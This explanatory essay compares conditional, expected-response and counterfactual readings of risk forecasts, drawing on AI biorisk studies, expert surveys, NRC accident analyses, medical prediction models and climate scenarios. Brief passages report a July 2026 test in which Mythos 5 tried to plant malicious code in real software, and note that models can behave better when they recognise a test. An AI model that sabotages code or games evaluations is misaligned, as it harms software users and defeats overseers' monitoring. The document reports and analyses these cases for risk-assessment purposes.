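
Surveys avoid the problem of refunded bets because researchers can ask experts directly what a policy would cause, but few do. Most questions about AI risk ask for a probability "if" something happens or "conditional on" it, and experts have to choose a reading themselves. Many questions also don't specify what governments, companies and the public will do about the danger in the meantime, so an expert who expects a vigorous response will give a lower figure than one who expects none.

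### A study of AI and pandemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of how large language models (LLMs) might help people cause epidemics. In the study, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They made estimates both with no condition and under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

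| Condition | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on a test of virology troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent users from bypassing safeguards, and the law makes sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes these differences as effects, writing that safeguards "could substantially reduce the risk". Its *About FRI* page presents conditional policy forecasts as a way to find the most promising policies. A policymaker who uses the figures that way needs the counterfactual reading.

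The 1.5% is hard to read as an effect of the test score, because the score itself doesn't cause epidemics. A developer could raise a model's score by training it on the answers without making an epidemic much more likely. A high score is worrying because of what else the model can probably do.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures. In 100 of them AI is highly capable in biology and the risk of an epidemic is 2.1%. In the other 900 AI is less capable and the risk is 0.1%. The overall risk is then 0.3%. If AI passes the test in 84 of the first group and 36 of the second, 70% of the futures with a pass have highly capable AI, and the risk given a pass is 0.7 × 2.1% + 0.3 × 0.1%, or 1.5%. These invented numbers reproduce both experts' medians even though the score itself has no effect on the risk. High capability raises the risk by 2 percentage points, which is more than the 1.2-point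 difference between the medians because the 0.3% already includes some futures with highly capable AI.

The influenza condition is closer to a cause, since someone who can make a virus can release it. But it is also evidence of other AI abilities, because an AI that could teach half of all non-experts to make influenza could probably help them plan an attack too. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists these two abilities separately. Its model draws on historical cases and expert judgement. If AI raises the share of science graduates able to make pathogens as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also enables them to design worrying attack plans, the modelled annual probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but readers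 can see which abilities AI is assumed to change.

The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% raises a similar question, because the experts only had to suppose that the safeguards were in place. If governments passed a screening law after a foiled attack, the law would also be evidence that someone had attempted one. If they passed it because they were good at preparing for disasters, it would suggest that other defences were strong. Imposing the safeguards could therefore reduce the risk by more than 0.85 percentage points, or by less.

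Even the captions to the study's main chart differ. The summary describes the chart as showing the risk "if certain evaluation results were achieved in the first quarter of 2026". The Forecasting Research Institute's blog post *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes it as showing the risk "if the evaluation were performed" in that quarter. Achieving a result could mean that the model acquires an ability, whereas performing a test only reveals an ability it already has.

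Most participants expected one of the conditions, AI matching the virologists, to be met only after 2030, but further testing showed that OpenAI's o3 model had met it by April 2025. Someone who had put the risk at 1.5% given this result, and then learned only that result, should have adopted 1.5% as their new estimate. In practice, they would also have learned that the result came years early and that no epidemic had followed so far, which might make them doubt that the test measures danger well.

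A later panel gave a much lower figure. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026), Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median estimate of the risk in 2028 was 0.3%, even though the question covered a slightly broader outcome, an outbreak that caused either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. This doesn't show that the 1.5% was wrong, because the panels had different members and the second may have expected better safeguards. But it would be a mistake to quote 1.5% as the current expert estimate just because AI has met the condition.

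### Forecasts about a trial

Parry and colleagues ran their survey alongside a randomised trial of whether LLMs help beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to LLMs and the internet, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had predicted 27% for the group with LLMs and 12% for the group without. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the comparison measures the effect of access to mid-2025 models.

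The forecasters also considered how different results in a trial like this one would change their estimates of the outbreak risk. This question clearly treats the result as evidence about the risk, since the result itself has almost no effect on whether anyone causes an outbreak. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the novices succeeded at the core tasks, and 1.3% if 50% did.

Parry and colleagues later told 65 of the forecasters the real result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which is close to the hypothetical answer for a 5% success rate. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts, so this isn't a pure test of conditioning. Still, few surveys of AI risk have compared what people say they would believe with what they come to believe.

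### What AI researchers answered

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* that the results of a further round in 2024 are "coming soon".

Some of the 2023 questions excluded human choice. Respondents estimated when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year "if they chose to". Respondents were told to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to. Their answers are therefore about what developers could do, and a law against using AI for one of the tasks would not make the estimate for that task wrong.

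Another question asked respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" and say when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. A separate question asked, without this assumption, when machines could do every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains this gap of about 70 years. They suggest it may be because respondents expected a major disruption to science, or because the second group had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. If the assumption explains even part of the gap, the forecast without it would be later than 2047. It is also unclear whether a treaty that halted AI research would count as a "negative disruption".

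The questions on catastrophe differ too. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction if someone develops AI that can outperform humans at all tasks. Respondents could assume that the technology exists, but they had to guess how carefully people would build it and how governments would react. Another question, without this condition, asked for the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The word "causing" makes the question about the consequences of AI, but respondents still had to guess whether anyone would build dangerous AI and whether anyone would stop them.

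*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered an adapted version of that question. The organisers added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", which presumably means that respondents should disregard efforts to hold AI back. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median was between 40% and 60%. The researchers list the added word among several possible reasons for the difference from the 2023 survey. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. To measure the word's effect, a survey would have to include it for a random half of respondents.

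Some researchers object to the survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading it because he thought many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people invited responded. If people who share Dietterich's objection are less worried and less likely to answer, the published averages are too high on either reading.

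### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians under two scenarios for progress up to 2030.

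| AI progress by 2030 | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute writes that such scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. The identification is only partial because fierce competition between countries could both speed up AI and make developers careless, in which case rapid progress would also be evidence of carelessness. A government that slowed AI down without easing the competition might not reduce the risk from 10% to 2%, for the same reason that a deliberate delay to AGI was less useful than a natural one in the earlier example.

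The experts' figures also allow for how people will react. In their written explanations, forecasters agreed that rapid progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a larger one could kill 10% of the population. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A reader who lowers the 10% risk estimate because they are sure governments will act may be counting the same response twice.

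Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separate the questions more carefully. They asked economists and other groups for unconditional forecasts, forecasts conditional on slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, and forecasts of the effects of six policies. The progress scenarios describe what AI can do, and they reminded participants that regulation or social norms could delay its use. Forecasters therefore had to predict how people would respond to a given level of AI capability.

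Given rapid AI progress, the experts expected the share of US adults in the workforce to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, but they attributed only about half of the fall to AI. Even though the forecast is conditional on rapid AI progress, treating the whole fall as AI's effect would roughly double their estimate of that effect.

Karger and colleagues also checked that people's conditional forecasts were consistent with their unconditional ones, and invited them to revise any that were not. For probabilities, the strictest such check would be whether the conditional figures, weighted by the probability of each condition, average to the unconditional figure. Epistemic probabilities always pass this check. In the example of the 1,000 developers, 60% deploy, with an 11.5% risk, and the rest cause no catastrophes, so the weighted average is 6.9%, which is the correct overall risk. Using the counterfactual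 figure of 21% instead would give 12.6%. An expert who correctly answered the counterfactual question could therefore look inconsistent and might revise a correct answer as a result.

### Three kinds of risk figure

A forecaster can estimate risk by assuming that nobody responds to the danger, by allowing for the response they expect, or by supposing that someone imposes a particular policy. The philosopher Toby Ord takes the second approach in *The Precipice* (2020). Allowing for humanity's likely efforts to reduce the risks, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six, including one in ten from AI that is not aligned with human values. Ord says that his figures would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual, but that this would have overstated the chance of a catastrophe. He compares humanity's situation to Russian roulette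 with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects people to remove in time. That suggests a risk of about one in three if they don't.

Such figures can be far apart. For example, suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be great or modest, and governments are more likely to respond when it is great because they see more warning signs.

| Danger | Chance that governments respond | Risk if they don't | Risk if they do |
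|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Modest | 30% | 10% | 4% |

If nobody responds, the risk is 50% when the danger is great and 10% when it is modest, which averages to 30%. If someone makes governments respond in every case, the average risk is 12%. If we allow for the response we expect, the risk is 23% when the danger is great and 8.2% when it is modest, which averages to 15.6%. Ord's practice corresponds to this last average.

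Someone who learns whether governments responded gets different answers again. Governments respond in 60% of cases, and the danger is great in three-quarters of those, so the risk given a response is (0.75 × 20%) + (0.25 × 4%), or 16%. The risk given no response is 15%. Someone comparing these figures might conclude that responding was useless or slightly harmful, even though it would reduce the risk from 30% to 12%.

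A commenter on an internet forum gave a 7% chance that any human will be alive in 100 years, but 98% if AI research were "magically stopped". The 98% is a figure for an imposed policy. "Magically" excludes the war, economic collapse or oppressive treaty that might be needed to stop research in practice, so the comparison isolates the danger that the commenter attributes to AI. If we learned that AI research had stopped, we would have to consider those possibilities. Suppose a treaty and a global collapse were the only explanations and equally likely, with a 98% chance of survival after the treaty and 60% after the collapse. The chance of survival would then be 79%.

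The commenter's 7% also depends on what they expect people to do. If an ordinary halt were as good as a magical one, a 10% chance of it would alone give humanity a 9.8% chance of survival, so the commenter must think such a halt has at most about a 7% chance of happening. Someone could share all the commenter's beliefs about the technology and still give much better odds of survival because they expect governments to act.

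### Public figures and warnings

Published lists of p(doom) figures rarely include any of this. The list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* runs from below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher who thinks advanced AI cannot be controlled. The same source warns that estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how institutions respond. The list gives 46% for Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback. In a 2023 post, Christiano gave 46% as the probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and 22% as the probability of an AI takeover.

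The list gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the outcome he had in mind: "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His figure is most naturally read as a forecast that takes into account everything people will do, including Anthropic's own safety work. It doesn't measure the risk of a regulator permitting Anthropic's next model, or how much risk a ban would prevent.

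The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an explicit conditional. In the book, they limit the claim to superintelligence built with techniques and understanding like today's. "Anyone" implies that it doesn't matter who the builder is or how careful they are. If that is right, the two readings agree, because hearing that a careful company had built it would not be reassuring. The readings give different probabilities for a reader who is only partly convinced by the book and thinks some builders might succeed and would know when to hold back.

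The title also leaves open whether anyone will build superintelligence, so it is consistent with a low overall risk if governments agree to stop. But the list's figure for Yudkowsky is above 95%. If that is an overall forecast, it leaves less than a 5% chance for a lasting ban and all other means of survival combined.

Other recent statements give no number. In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported that Christiano had told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". This sentence has no "if", so it appears to allow for what developers and governments will do in that time. But people give such warnings partly to change what others do, and someone who believed the risk was high only if nobody acted might use the same words.

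In the same month, Anthropic stated that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI that accelerates AI progress. It said so in an amended S-1, a document that a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects enough acceleration, and the company said that its judgement was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The judgement is therefore a forecast, though someone who hears only that Anthropic met the threshold may think the company has measured the acceleration. The forecast depends partly on Anthropic's own plans, since the company has to build the future models. Acting on a forecast is reasonable for a safety policy, because precautions might come too late if a company waited for the measurement.

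### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A warning can turn out false because people heed it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, analyse forecasts that influence what they predict. They call a forecast F of an outcome Y correct if it matches the probability of Y once F has been published, written F = P(Y|do(F)).

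Sometimes no forecast can be correct. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if a forecast puts the probability of many Covid-19 cases above 50%. Distancing always prevents a large outbreak, and without it one always happens. Any forecast above 50%, such as 90%, therefore leads to distancing and few cases, while any other forecast, such as 10%, leads to no distancing and many cases.

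A correct forecast may be less useful than an incorrect one. Suppose the risk from AI is 30% without a government response and 12% with one, and the probability of a response is three times the published forecast. A forecaster who publishes 30% makes a response 90% likely, which reduces the actual risk to 13.8%. The only forecast that matches the resulting risk is about 19.5%, which makes a response about 58% likely. The forecaster who publishes 30% will seem alarmist, but the actual risk will be lower than if they had published the correct forecast.

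Boeken and colleagues' remedy is to publish a forecast for each possible action. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster can say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, and both statements remain true whatever policymakers do. Boeken and colleagues prove that this is guaranteed to work only if the forecast gives no further information about the outcome once we know which action people took. This condition holds if the forecast influences the outcome only through the action and no hidden common cause affects both the action and the outcome.

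The condition about common causes is hard to meet for AI. In the example of great and modest danger, the risk given a response is 16%, because governments respond mostly when the danger is great. If a forecaster publishes that figure in a report so alarming that all governments respond, a response is no longer a sign of great danger, and the risk given a response falls to 12%. The forecast has then altered its own outcome even though it was conditional. The counterfactual risk was 12% from the start, and publishing that figure would not have changed it.

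Like traders in decision markets, forecasters can gain by steering a decision with a false forecast. The Brier score, a common scoring method, penalises a forecaster by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. Suppose disaster has a probability of 98% under policy A and 30% under policy B. An honest forecaster will persuade the government to choose B and can expect a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster who falsely puts the risk under B at 99% will persuade it to choose A, where the expected penalty is only 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. The false forecast will never be checked, because B was not chosen. Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scores generally have this kind of weakness. One of their solutions is to base the forecaster's reward partly on how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker.

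The same problem could arise with AI systems that make forecasts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a forecasting system on a fixed set of data, so that it is never rewarded for the effects of its published forecasts. Separate software would make a counterfactual estimate of how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm compared with not answering, and would withhold the answer if the increase seemed too large. The proposal is still theoretical, and the paper specifies only the requirements for preparing the training data, not a finished method.

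### Can we put a probability on our own choices?

Some critics say p(doom) is meaningless because the outcome depends on what we do. On this view, asking for the probability that AI destroys humanity is like a driver asking how likely they are to turn left at the next junction, when they should be deciding whether to turn.

The comparison suits a person who controls the outcome, but "we" are billions of people, and nobody controls what all of them do. Forecasters routinely put probabilities on elections and wars, which also depend on human choices. In the example of great and modest danger, a citizen with no influence on policy can reasonably use the overall figure of 15.6% when deciding how much to save for old age. The objection is strongest for those whose own choices determine the risk, such as a government deciding whether to respond. It can't use the overall figure because its choice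 determines whether the risk is 30% or 12%.

Many actors control only some of the decisions that affect AI risk. A large AI company, for example, controls its own models but not its competitors'. It could ask for the risk if it pauses and the risk if it continues, each allowing for how competitors would probably react. Both estimates would then include a forecast of other people's behaviour but not of the company's own decision.

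A high figure may also raise the risk by making people fatalistic, since those who conclude from a p(doom) of 90% that nothing can help may make less effort. Ord guards against this by saying that humanity could bring the risk below his estimates if it does better than he expects. The commenter's pair of figures does the same, because readers can see from the 98% that even someone who expects disaster thinks people could avoid it.

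Researchers can also analyse the danger without giving a probability. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace how a failure might spread, how attempts to intervene might fail and why humanity might be unable to recover. They require separate evidence for each step and distinguish extinction from the permanent collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human influence. This draws attention to the points where people could act. But a government with a limited budget also has to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which requires at least a rough idea of how likely each disaster is.

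### Belief and plausibility

Lohn would keep asking experts for probabilities but add two other measures, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. The gap between them represents ignorance. For Lohn's half-seen die, which has stars on between one and four of its six faces, the Belief that it will land on a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6.

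An expert can express all this with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the ordinary probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. Very different views can then have the same probability:

| Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
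| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

The first expert thinks the evidence is complete and mostly reassuring, while the second has almost no evidence either way. Lohn also shows that the sceptical group, with a probability of 0.001, and the concerned group, with 0.25, could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics had much stronger evidence against it. Nobody asked either group the questions that would show whether this was true.

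Combining several experts' views is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each adds evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the remaining 85% and 80% are instead certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief is about 4% under one standard rule and 3% under another. The second rule treats conflict between experts as ignorance, so it gives a Plausibility of 32%, compared with 4% under the first. Lohn acknowledges that it is an important shortcoming to have several methods that give such different results, and that experts may be no more accurate about Belief than about probability.

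These measures don't separate ignorance about AI from uncertainty about what people will do. An expert might be unsure whether alignment is hard, which research could settle, and whether governments will regulate AI, which is up to those governments. A government could ask for a separate set of three numbers for each policy it is considering.

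## How do nuclear safety, medicine and climate science mark the difference?

When a US nuclear plant has a serious malfunction but its reactor escapes damage, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may calculate how probable the damage was. It does this through its accident sequence precursor programme, set up after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines the main measure, the conditional core damage probability, as the probability that the reactor core suffers damage given the event that started the trouble, such as a loss of electric power. An event normally counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. Three Mile Island is not on the list of significant precursors because its core did suffer damage.

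### A storm in Iowa

On 10 August 2020, winds above 100 miles per hour hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and damaged all six of its outside power sources. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel still needed cooling. Two diesel generators supplied emergency power for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water system, so operators bypassed the strainer, and the generator kept running. The core was unharmed, and inspectors found no violations of more than minor significance. The NRC's *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds* (2021) nevertheless puts the conditional core damage probability at 0.08%.

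The analyst calculated this figure using a model of the plant that traces how a malfunction can lead to core damage. The analyst set the probability of losing outside power in a storm to 1 and the probability of every other starting event to 0. The analyst then marked everything that had been unavailable that day as failed, including the strainer, a fire pump under maintenance and the recovery of outside power within 12 hours. The generators had worked, but the analyst gave them their usual probability of failing. The table shows the most probable paths to core damage.

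| Path to core damage after the loss of outside power | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Both generators fail, both high-pressure cooling systems fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes | 0.023% | 35% |
| Both generators fail, and cooling works at first, but venting of the reactor's containment fails | 0.009% | 15% |
| Both generators fail, and so do the portable ones | 0.006% | 10% |
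| Both generators fail, and operators don't declare the emergency that brings in portable equipment | 0.005% | 7% |
| All other paths | 0.022% | 33% |

(These are single best estimates, which add up to slightly less than the average of 0.08%.)

Someone who knows that the day ended without core damage should give core damage a probability of zero, so the 0.08% can't be an epistemic probability given everything we know. It is the counterfactual probability of core damage if the storm and the failures had been the same but the equipment that worked could have failed. In the NRC's handbook, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), this method is called the "Failure Memory Approach", because analysts keep the failures they observed but treat the successes as possible failures.

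The rule specifies which facts to hold fixed, which imaging leaves open. The convention is cautious because the strainer might have stayed clear, just as the generators might have stopped. It also means that the 0.08% was not the chance of core damage at any particular moment, because when the power failed, nobody knew that the strainer would clog that night.

The handbook warns against using the event to update the estimated frequency of such events, because that is "a different calculation". A regulator needs that frequency to decide what to do about other plants, so after the storm the NRC made a second analysis of selected plants, using the normal frequency of power losses from bad weather instead of setting it to 1. If a storm cut off a plant's outside power once in 200 years, and the risk of core damage was then one in 1,250, such storms would add a risk of four in a million per year.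 The one-in-1,250 figure would therefore be badly misleading as a forecast for next year.

### A broken generator and one under maintenance

Another calculation in the handbook nearly captures the difference between learning a fact and bringing it about. A plant has three diesel generators, each with a 2.7% probability of failing while running. One is unavailable, and the analyst wants the probability that the other two fail in a way that involves a shared cause.

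- If the first generator is out for planned maintenance, the probability is 0.025%.
- If the first generator has failed, the probability is 0.39%.

The plant has two generators left whether the third failed or was taken out of service on schedule, but the probability is about 16 times higher after a failure. A failure is evidence of a problem, such as poor maintenance, that may affect all three generators. A scheduled removal provides no such evidence. An estimate that is counterfactual as a whole can therefore include epistemic steps. The handbook also forbids analysts to lower the 0.39% because the other two generators later passed a test. That rule is reasonable for measuring how serious a past event was, but a prediction of whether the generators will work tomorrow should take the test into account.

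AI companies and regulators could analyse incidents in this way. After the July 2026 test in which Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in real software, an analyst could take the attempt and any failed safeguards as given, and assume that the safeguards that worked could have failed. The analyst could then estimate the probability of serious harm and identify the most probable paths to it. If one monitoring system had missed the attempt, the analyst should raise the probability that similar systems would miss it too.

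Severity matters more than the number of incidents. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors in ten years, but two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. A company that published only its number of incidents would leave out most of what a regulator needs.

AI lacks data on how often components fail. The NRC can estimate the reliability of a diesel generator from the records of many similar machines, and its handbook draws on analyses of more than 900 accident precursors since 1969. AI safeguards change with each new model, and a model, unlike a generator, can behave better when it recognises a test.

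Even the NRC had little data on Duane Arnold's portable equipment, so it assumed that this equipment was three times as likely to fail as permanent equipment and also published results for other assumptions. The probability of core damage was 0.12% if the portable equipment was ten times as likely to fail as permanent equipment, and 0.78% if the analyst assumed the portable equipment would not help. AI developers could also publish results for several assumptions, even when they can't justify a single failure rate.

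### Credence about a rate

The NRC also gives a range for the 0.08%, from 0.01% at the fifth percentile to 0.2% at the 95th. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick described this kind of estimate in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), an influential engineering paper. They used "frequency" for how often something would happen in a long series of trials, real or imaginary, and "probability" for a person's confidence. A "probability of frequency" is a credence about a rate. In the Duane Arnold case, the analyst is 90% confident that, in a long imagined series of identical storms, between one in 10,000 and one in 500 would damage the core.

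Engineers draw a related distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation, such as whether a generator with a known failure rate fails on a given day. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the failure rate. More testing reduces only the epistemic kind. The boundary depends partly on the model, because a mechanic who opened the generator might be able to predict a failure that an analyst treats as random.

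Epistemic uncertainty is different from the epistemic reading of a conditional, despite the shared word. In the example of the 1,000 developers, uncertainty about whether alignment is hard is epistemic. If it is hard, each deployment has a 40% risk of catastrophe, and uncertainty about whether a particular deployment ends in one is aleatory. Both readings include both kinds of uncertainty, because they average the same two rates and differ only in the credences they give them. An expert who published those rates and credences would show how unsure they were about the rate, but readers still couldn't tell whether the expert had treated deployment as news or as an order. The only connection between the two distinctions is that both readings give the same answer for someone who already knows the hidden common cause.

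AI forecasters could copy the format and give their credences in several possible rates instead of a single percentage. They would have to specify which repeated event the rate describes. We can easily imagine the same storm hitting the same plant many times, but "many creations of superintelligence" could involve different designs, builders or governments, and each choice gives a different rate.

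### The patients who looked safe

Medicine has many repeated cases, but they can mislead when doctors have already responded to the danger. In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One system learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that this was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

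In a hypothetical group of 1,000 asthma patients with pneumonia, 950 go to intensive care, where 6% die, and 50 similar patients stay at home, where 30% die. In total, 72 patients die (57 + 15), or 7.2%. An insurer who expects hospitals to continue as before should use the 7.2%. A doctor thinking of sending a patient home needs the 30%, and using 7.2% instead would put the risk at about a quarter of the true figure. The 7.2% includes the effect of the hospitals' response to the danger, just as Toby Ord's estimates include the effect of humanity's likely efforts to reduce the risks it faces.

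The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks might contain. They chose a simpler statistical model because, although it had also learned the asthma rule, they could see the rule and correct it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, of whom about 11% had died. It learned the asthma rule again and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma rule or having experts change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it would still leave the estimate for untreated asthma patients too low. The records contain few such patients, so experts would have to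 judge how far to raise the estimate.

### Prediction under intervention

The doctor needs a "prediction under intervention", which estimates a patient's risk under each treatment the doctor might choose. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes three common ways of handling treatment, none of which provides this.

The first is to include treatment among the facts that predict the outcome. A model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand gives one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If the user changes only the medication entry, her estimated risk drops to 8%. It would be a serious mistake to conclude that she should stop taking the medication, because people take it when they have had high blood pressure, which raises their risk, and the model had no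 record of past high blood pressure.

Researchers may instead study only people who received a treatment, or only those who didn't. A review of 58 studies on heart-lung machines found that all of them used only patients who had been put on one, even though the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide who should be.

The third way is to ignore treatment, as in the pneumonia project. QRISK3, a British model that doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a milder form of this problem. Some people in its data may have avoided heart disease because they started taking statins during the study.

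In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a treatment, so ordinary predictive methods can estimate the risk under each option. But trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. With ordinary records, researchers need further assumptions. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) lists three technical ones:

- Consistency: the treatment in the prediction is the same as the one patients in the records received.
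- Exchangeability: once we take the recorded facts into account, patients who received different treatments are otherwise comparable.
- Positivity: every relevant kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment.

Under these conditions, researchers can calculate something like P(B|do(A)) from the records. The same review says a counterfactual interpretation also requires clearly defined treatments and outcomes, and validation against suitable clinical evidence.

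Van Geloven and colleagues want guidelines for clinical risk models to make developers state at the outset which treatment decision a model should support, and then estimate the matching risk. Current guidance is less demanding. TRIPOD+AI (2024), a reporting checklist, includes a model's intended purpose, what treatments the patients received and how the analysis handled them. The 34 main questions in PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging a model's quality, cover participants and data sources, predictors, outcomes and analysis, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool. None of these four headings is about the treatment decision.

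*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applied such models to 4 million people in British health records. In the best models, the predicted risks closely matched how often people became ill. This supports the predictions for the care people actually received, but it can't confirm what would have happened under other care. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) warns that a model that is accurate under past treatment decisions may be unreliable under different ones, and may fail badly when it extrapolates to treatments that the records hardly cover.

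AI risk reports could adopt van Geloven and colleagues' proposal with little extra work. A company could name the decision that a figure is meant to inform, such as whether to release a model now or delay it for six months, and give the risk under each option. It could also say which safeguards and government responses each figure includes.

Estimating these risks from records would be much harder. There are no records of superintelligent systems, and positivity may fail even for current models, because developers rarely release a system they believe to be dangerous. Doctors can also usually assume that treating one patient doesn't affect another, except with infectious diseases, but when one AI company releases a model, its competitors may change their plans.

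### Climate projections and emissions scenarios

Climate scientists use "forecast" or "prediction" for an estimate of what will probably happen, and "projection" for an estimate of what would happen under stated assumptions. The 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projects warming under five scenarios for future emissions. Three are shown here, with warming measured from the 1850–1900 average to the 2081–2100 average.

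| Emissions scenario | Best estimate | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.4°C | 1.0–1.8°C |
| Intermediate | 2.7°C | 2.1–3.5°C |
| Very high | 4.4°C | 3.3–5.7°C |

The ranges cover uncertainty about how the climate will respond, but not about what people will do. The IPCC doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so we can't average the rows to get a forecast.

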